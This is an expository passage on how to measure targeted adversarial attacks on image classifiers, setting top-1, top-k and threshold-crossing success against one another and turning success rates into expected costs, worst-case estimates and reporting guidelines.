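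The attack should use its full budget to raise the score of t as far as possible, and the evaluator should keep the highest score that any step or restart reaches for each image. This goal does not depend on τ, so the same results give the crossing rate at every threshold. Stutz and colleagues similarly kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT gave an error of 23.6%, while taking the worst case for each image over 84 runs gave 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so relying on one run would have exaggerated CCAT's advantage.

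## When the metrics disagree, and which to use for which risk

Top-1 success, top-k success and the threshold-crossing rate are all computed from the same list of scores, but they can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Softmax scores limit how far the metrics can diverge, while sigmoid scores impose almost no limit.

### What a score implies about rank

The scores of a softmax classifier add up to one, as *GSBA^K* (2025) specifies when it defines attacks on the top-K list. A class with a high score must rank near the top, because too little of that total is left for many other classes to score higher.

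To prove this, suppose t misses the top k. Then at least k classes score higher than t. Together with t, they add up to more than k + 1 times the score of t. This sum can't exceed one, so t must score less than 1/(k + 1). It follows that

if sₜ > 1/(k + 1), then t is in the top k

A score above 1/2 guarantees that the target class t ranks first, and a score above 1/6 guarantees that it ranks in the top five. Lower thresholds would not guarantee these ranks. For example, t can score 0.49 and still rank below another class that scores 0.50.

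In the other direction, first place guarantees very little. The highest of C scores can't be below their average, which is 1/C, so

if t ranks first, then sₜ ≥ 1/C

With 1,000 classes, that is a score of only 0.001.

Among C classes, the top class has a softmax score of at least 1/C, and any class scoring above 1/3 is in the top two, but neither statement holds in reverse. If three classes score 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the second scores above 1/3 but isn't first. If they score 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the second is in the top two with a score far below 1/3. Changing the softmax temperature can move the score of a clear top class to any value between 1/C and 1 without changing its rank.

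For a whole test set, the first statement means that the crossing rate at any τ above 1/(k + 1) can't exceed top-k success. If an attack lifts t past 0.2 on 30% of images, then t is in the top five on at least 30% of images, and possibly many more.

Sigmoid scores don't have to sum to 1, so the target label t can score high without ranking high, or rank first with a low score. In a picture of a crowded street, a network with 80 labels might give twelve other labels 0.95 and t 0.90, which puts t in 13th place. On a photograph of a blank wall, t might rank first with a score of 0.01, whereas the top softmax score among 80 labels is always at least 1/80.

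### Two attacks in opposite orders

Two hypothetical attacks on a softmax classifier with 1,000 classes both target class t and are tested on images outside t. Attack A ranks t first with a score of 0.95 on 40% of the images, and leaves it 400th with a score near zero on the other 60%. Attack B ranks t first with a score of 0.45 on 25% of the images, third with 0.15 on 65%, and 50th with a score near zero on 10%.

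The last two rows of the table give the false-positive rate when every image is attacked, divided by the average clean rate. The clean rates assume 80% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 success | 40% | 25% |
| Top-5 success | 40% | 90% |
| Crossing rate at τ = 0.9 | 40% | 0% |
| Crossing rate at τ = 0.1 | 40% | 90% |
| Mean rank of t | 240.4 | 7.2 |
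| Top-1 inflation (baseline 0.02%) | 2,000-fold | 1,250-fold |
| Top-5 inflation (baseline 0.405%) | about 99-fold | about 222-fold |

Attack A has higher top-k success when k is 1 or 2, and attack B when k is between 3 and 399. Attack B also crosses thresholds up to 0.15 more often, while attack A more often crosses thresholds from there up to 0.95. The choice of measure therefore determines which attack looks stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured a much milder reversal, between mean rank and top-1 success, on MobileNetV2.

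The top-1 and top-5 inflation ratios have different baselines. Attack B puts the target class in the top five far more often than in first place, but its ratio falls from 1,250 to 222 because the target class also appears in the top five for clean images about twenty times as often as it ranks first. The ratios can be used to compare two attacks under the same decision rule, but not to judge which rule is more vulnerable.

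Attack B also shows that the rule about scores and ranks doesn't work in reverse. A score above 0.2 guarantees t a place in the top five, but t scores above 0.2 on only 25% of B's images, even though it is in the top five on 90% of them.

In face recognition, the top match often has a weak score, even without an attack. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, tested programs that search for a face among photographs of up to 12 million people. In thousands of searches, the right person ranked first but scored below a threshold that a real system might need. With good portraits, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. But when the threshold was strict enough that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the database returned anyone, the two best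 programs missed 3% to 5% of the people in the database, and the others in the comparison missed more than 8%.

An earlier edition, NIST (2019), reports that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranks first but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones. These were ordinary photographs, so the figures don't measure any attack, but they show that success by rank can be a poor guide to success by threshold. An impostor who ranks first in such a search may still score below the threshold and be rejected.

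### From a rate to an expected cost

A success rate becomes a risk only when combined with the number of altered images and the harm that each false report does. Multiplying the difference form of inflation by the number of images gives the expected cost of an attack:

expected extra cost = c · N · a · (s − FPR₀)

N is the number of images outside t that the system receives, and c is the cost of one false report. As before, a is the attack share, s is the success rate and FPR₀ is the clean rate. Both rates are measured under the system's own decision rule.

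Suppose a million images outside t arrive and attackers have altered 1,000 of them. The two attacks then have these effects:

| Decision rule | False reports of t without an attack | Extra from attack A | Extra from attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 200 | 400 | 250 |
| Top five labels | 4,050 | 396 | 896 |

Attack A triples the number of false top labels. Attack B adds more than twice as many false reports as Attack A, but it adds them to the top-5 lists, where they increase the total by only 22%. Which attack is worse depends on c. A false entry on a list of suggestions usually does much less harm than a false label that a machine acts on.

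The cost can also depend on what the image shows. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that only some of the errors an attacker can cause pose a real threat. They record the harm of each error in a cost matrix, with one entry for every pair of true and reported class. If the costs differ, the evaluator applies the formula to each source class separately and adds up the results. Suppose attackers alter 1,000 signs for a speed limit of 30 and 1,000 for a limit of 70 so that a car will read them all as 80. The attack works on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, but misreading a 30 does 100 times as much harm as misreading a 70. The 30 signs then account for 20 times as much of the expected cost as the 70 signs, although the attack's success rate on them is only one-fifth as high.

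In one experiment, Zhang and Evans imagined a forger who raises the digits on a cheque. The cost of each change was the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 2 cost 1 and turning it into a 9 cost 64. They computed an upper bound on the average cost per digit that any attack could cause within an L∞ budget of 0.2 on a 0–1 pixel scale. The bound was 2.245 for a network trained to resist all errors equally. Training with these costs reduced it to 0.947, while the error rate on clean digits barely changed (3.47% compared with 3.39%).

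Their total can overstate the damage, however, because it adds the costs of every class that the bound fails to rule out. A 1 that might become either a 7 or a 9 contributes 36 + 64 = 100, but the network can read one altered image as only one digit, so the forger can gain at most 64. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of sum. Reducing this sum is reasonable in training, but an estimate of harm should count only the costliest reachable class for each image.

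An attacker who knows which errors are most harmful will aim for them, so an average over randomly chosen targets may understate the risk. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) tested attacks designed to raise the expected cost instead of the number of errors. Image classifiers trained on targeted adversarial examples were still vulnerable to these attacks. Much of that work assumes that the attacker knows the cost matrix, which an outsider may not.

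### Averages and worst cases

Expected cost is the right measure when harms add up, such as when each false alarm takes two minutes of a guard's time. It is much less useful when an attacker needs a door to open only once. Wang and colleagues measured a 0.9% success rate for one transfer attack on a transformer. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 different images has about a 60% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. An operator who can't limit the number of attempts should ask whether any image works and which target is easiest to reach.

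Like Carlini and Wagner, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "worst case" for the target that is hardest to reach, but the defender's worst case is the easiest target to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined every pair of source and target class and found none that was practically out of reach, though their attacks could change the image as much as necessary. At a fixed budget, some pairs may be safe.

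For the network trained to resist all errors equally, Zhang and Evans could not rule out an attack turning 10% of 9s into 4s, compared with only 0.26% of 1s into 9s. These figures are upper limits on success, not measured attack rates, and they come from a small network for handwritten digits.

The same method can give an upper limit on the false-positive rate of one class under attack. In the network trained for general robustness, 198 of the 8,865 test digits that were not 1s (2.23%) lacked a guarantee against being classified as a 1. That network's overall figure was 13.8%, which counts every digit that might be misclassified as any other digit, so someone worried only about false 1s would greatly overestimate the risk by using it. When Zhang and Evans trained a network specifically to prevent false 1s, the number of digits without a guarantee against being classified as a 1 fell to 12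 (0.14%).

Xin and colleagues provide a guarantee for one image and one target. They use the same method of voting over noisy copies as Jia and colleagues, but compare the winning class with t instead of with its strongest rival:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(pₜ))

Here p is the winning class's share of the votes and pₜ is t's share. In the earlier example, σ was 0.5 and the three leading classes had 50%, 30% and 10% of the votes. The ordinary radius was 0.13, but if t is the class with 10%, no change with an L2 length below 0.32 can put it first. The targeted radius is never smaller than the ordinary one, so an ordinary certificate is valid for targeted attacks, but its radius is often smaller than it needs to be.

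Without such a guarantee, the evaluator has to estimate the worst case from measurements, and the highest of many measured rates is partly luck. Suppose a classifier has 90 pairs of source and target class, an attack succeeds on exactly 5% of images for every pair, and the evaluator tests 100 images per pair. On average, about one pair would show a rate of 11% or more by chance. Retesting the apparent worst pair on new images would correct this.

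### Which measure for which use

The operator's own decision rule should determine the main measure. The other figures in this table make it possible to interpret.

| Use of the output | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts on the top label | top-1 false-positive rate of t under attack | clean rate, precision |
| Software acts when t reaches τ | crossing rate at τ | clean false-positive and true-positive rates at τ |
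| People choose from k suggestions | top-k success at the k shown | clean top-k rate, position of t on the list |
| People review alarms | extra alarms per day | number they can check, scores above τ |
| Researchers compare attacks | top-1 success at a fixed budget | distribution of ranks and scores |

When software acts on its own, nobody checks a false report before it takes effect. Precision matters most if t is rare, as the earlier example showed. Attack B puts t in third place in 65% of cases, which would be harmless to a system that reads only the top label.

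*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) contrasts two policies for a face search. Under the first, a person reviews up to eight candidates, whatever their scores, while under the second, the system returns only candidates that score above a threshold. In the talk's example, the top eight candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016, and the threshold is 3.0. An attacker would need a score just above 0.016 to get onto the first list, but above 3.0 to get onto the second, so the same programs and photographs would produce very different success rates under the two policies.

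A list of fixed length also differs from an alarm because it always contains k labels, so an attack that adds t pushes another label off. The extra harm is the harm of showing t minus the harm of showing the label it replaced. If both are harmless wrong guesses, the attack has done no damage, even though it counts as a top-k success.

Harm also depends on where the false suggestion appears in the list. Suppose users accept a false suggestion 30% of the time when it is first and 5% of the time when it is third. For every 1,000 altered images, attack A leads to 120 accepted suggestions and attack B to about 108, so A does slightly more harm despite its much lower top-5 success. If users instead accept third-place suggestions 10% of the time, B leads to 140 and does more harm. The service's own records of which suggestions users choose would be a better guide to harm than any success rate.

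When people review alarms, their time is often the limit. Grother and colleagues explain that investigators can examine long lists of candidates, while systems with many searches and too few reviewers need a higher threshold, which reduces false positives but misses more true matches. Suppose a camera takes 100,000 pictures a day that contain no knife, and 0.1% of them cause a false alarm. If an attacker alters 100 of these pictures and 40% of those pass the threshold, the guards have about 140 false alarms to check instead of 100. If they can check only 120, about 20 will go unchecked.

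The scores then matter even above τ. Guards who start with the highest scores will check altered images that score 0.95 before a real knife that scores 0.91. An attack can thus hide a true alarm without changing the knife's score. The distribution of scores above τ shows this, but the crossing rate at τ doesn't.

Researchers who compare attacks often have no particular system in mind, so it makes sense for them to use a broader set of measures. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) notes that top-1 accuracy can mislead when an attack only swaps classes within the top k, and proposes two ranking measures. One of them, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the rank. For t, it is 1 in first place, 1/3 in third and almost 0 in 400th. Its average is 0.40 for attack A and 0.47 for attack B, a much smaller gap than their mean ranks of 240.4 and 7.2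 suggest. Reciprocal rank avoids the mean rank's sensitivity to a few very bad failures, but the value it gives to third place is still arbitrary.

Rauber and colleagues built Foolbox around the idea that the most comparable measure of robustness is the smallest change that makes an attack succeed. This measure removes the need to choose a budget, but the result still depends on the decision rule for success. The smallest change that puts the target class t in the top five can't be larger than the smallest that puts it first, and it may be much smaller.

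### The case for top-1 success alone

Researchers have good reasons to prefer a single, simple metric such as top-1 success. It needs no choice of k or τ, it doesn't change with the softmax temperature, and most earlier papers report it. Adding metrics also makes it easier for an author to emphasise whichever one favours a new method. And the metrics often agree. When Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and number of steps of an untargeted attack, the mean rank of the true class followed the same overall trend as top-1 success.

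These reasons justify reporting top-1 success in every paper as a common reference point, but they don't justify leaving out the other metrics. Attacks A and B show that the ranking can reverse between metrics, and a reader who has only the top-1 rates can't tell whether it has. A shared metric also doesn't make results comparable by itself, as the tenfold gap between two published transfer rates for the SU attack showed. Selective reporting is a real danger, but authors can avoid it by naming the main metric before running the tests.

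Saving the rank and score of t for each image before and after the attack takes little extra work, because an evaluator who checks whether t came first already has all the scores. For a test with 1,000 images, that is 4,000 numbers. Anyone could then calculate top-k success at any k, the crossing rate at any τ and the corresponding clean rates. For claims about high thresholds, the scores must come from an attack that didn't stop as soon as t ranked first.

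### What to report

Rauber and colleagues also ask Foolbox users to state the software version and any changed settings, because even a minor version update can affect the results. For a targeted attack, a useful report would include:

- **Decision rule:** top label, top k with the value of k, or threshold τ, and whether the scores are softmax or sigmoid.
- **Images and targets:** how many source images the test used, which ones it excluded, and how the evaluator chose t.
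- **Attack:** the budget and norm, what the attacker knew, the number of steps and restarts, what the attack tried to maximise, and the software version.
- **Clean rate:** how often the classifier reported t on clean images outside t under the same rule, and how many images this figure is based on.
- **Rate under attack:** the success rate with a confidence interval, both averaged over targets and for the easiest target.
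- **Data for each image:** the rank and score of t before and after the attack.
- **Assumptions about use:** for any claim about a real system, the attack share, the number of images it receives and the cost of a false report.
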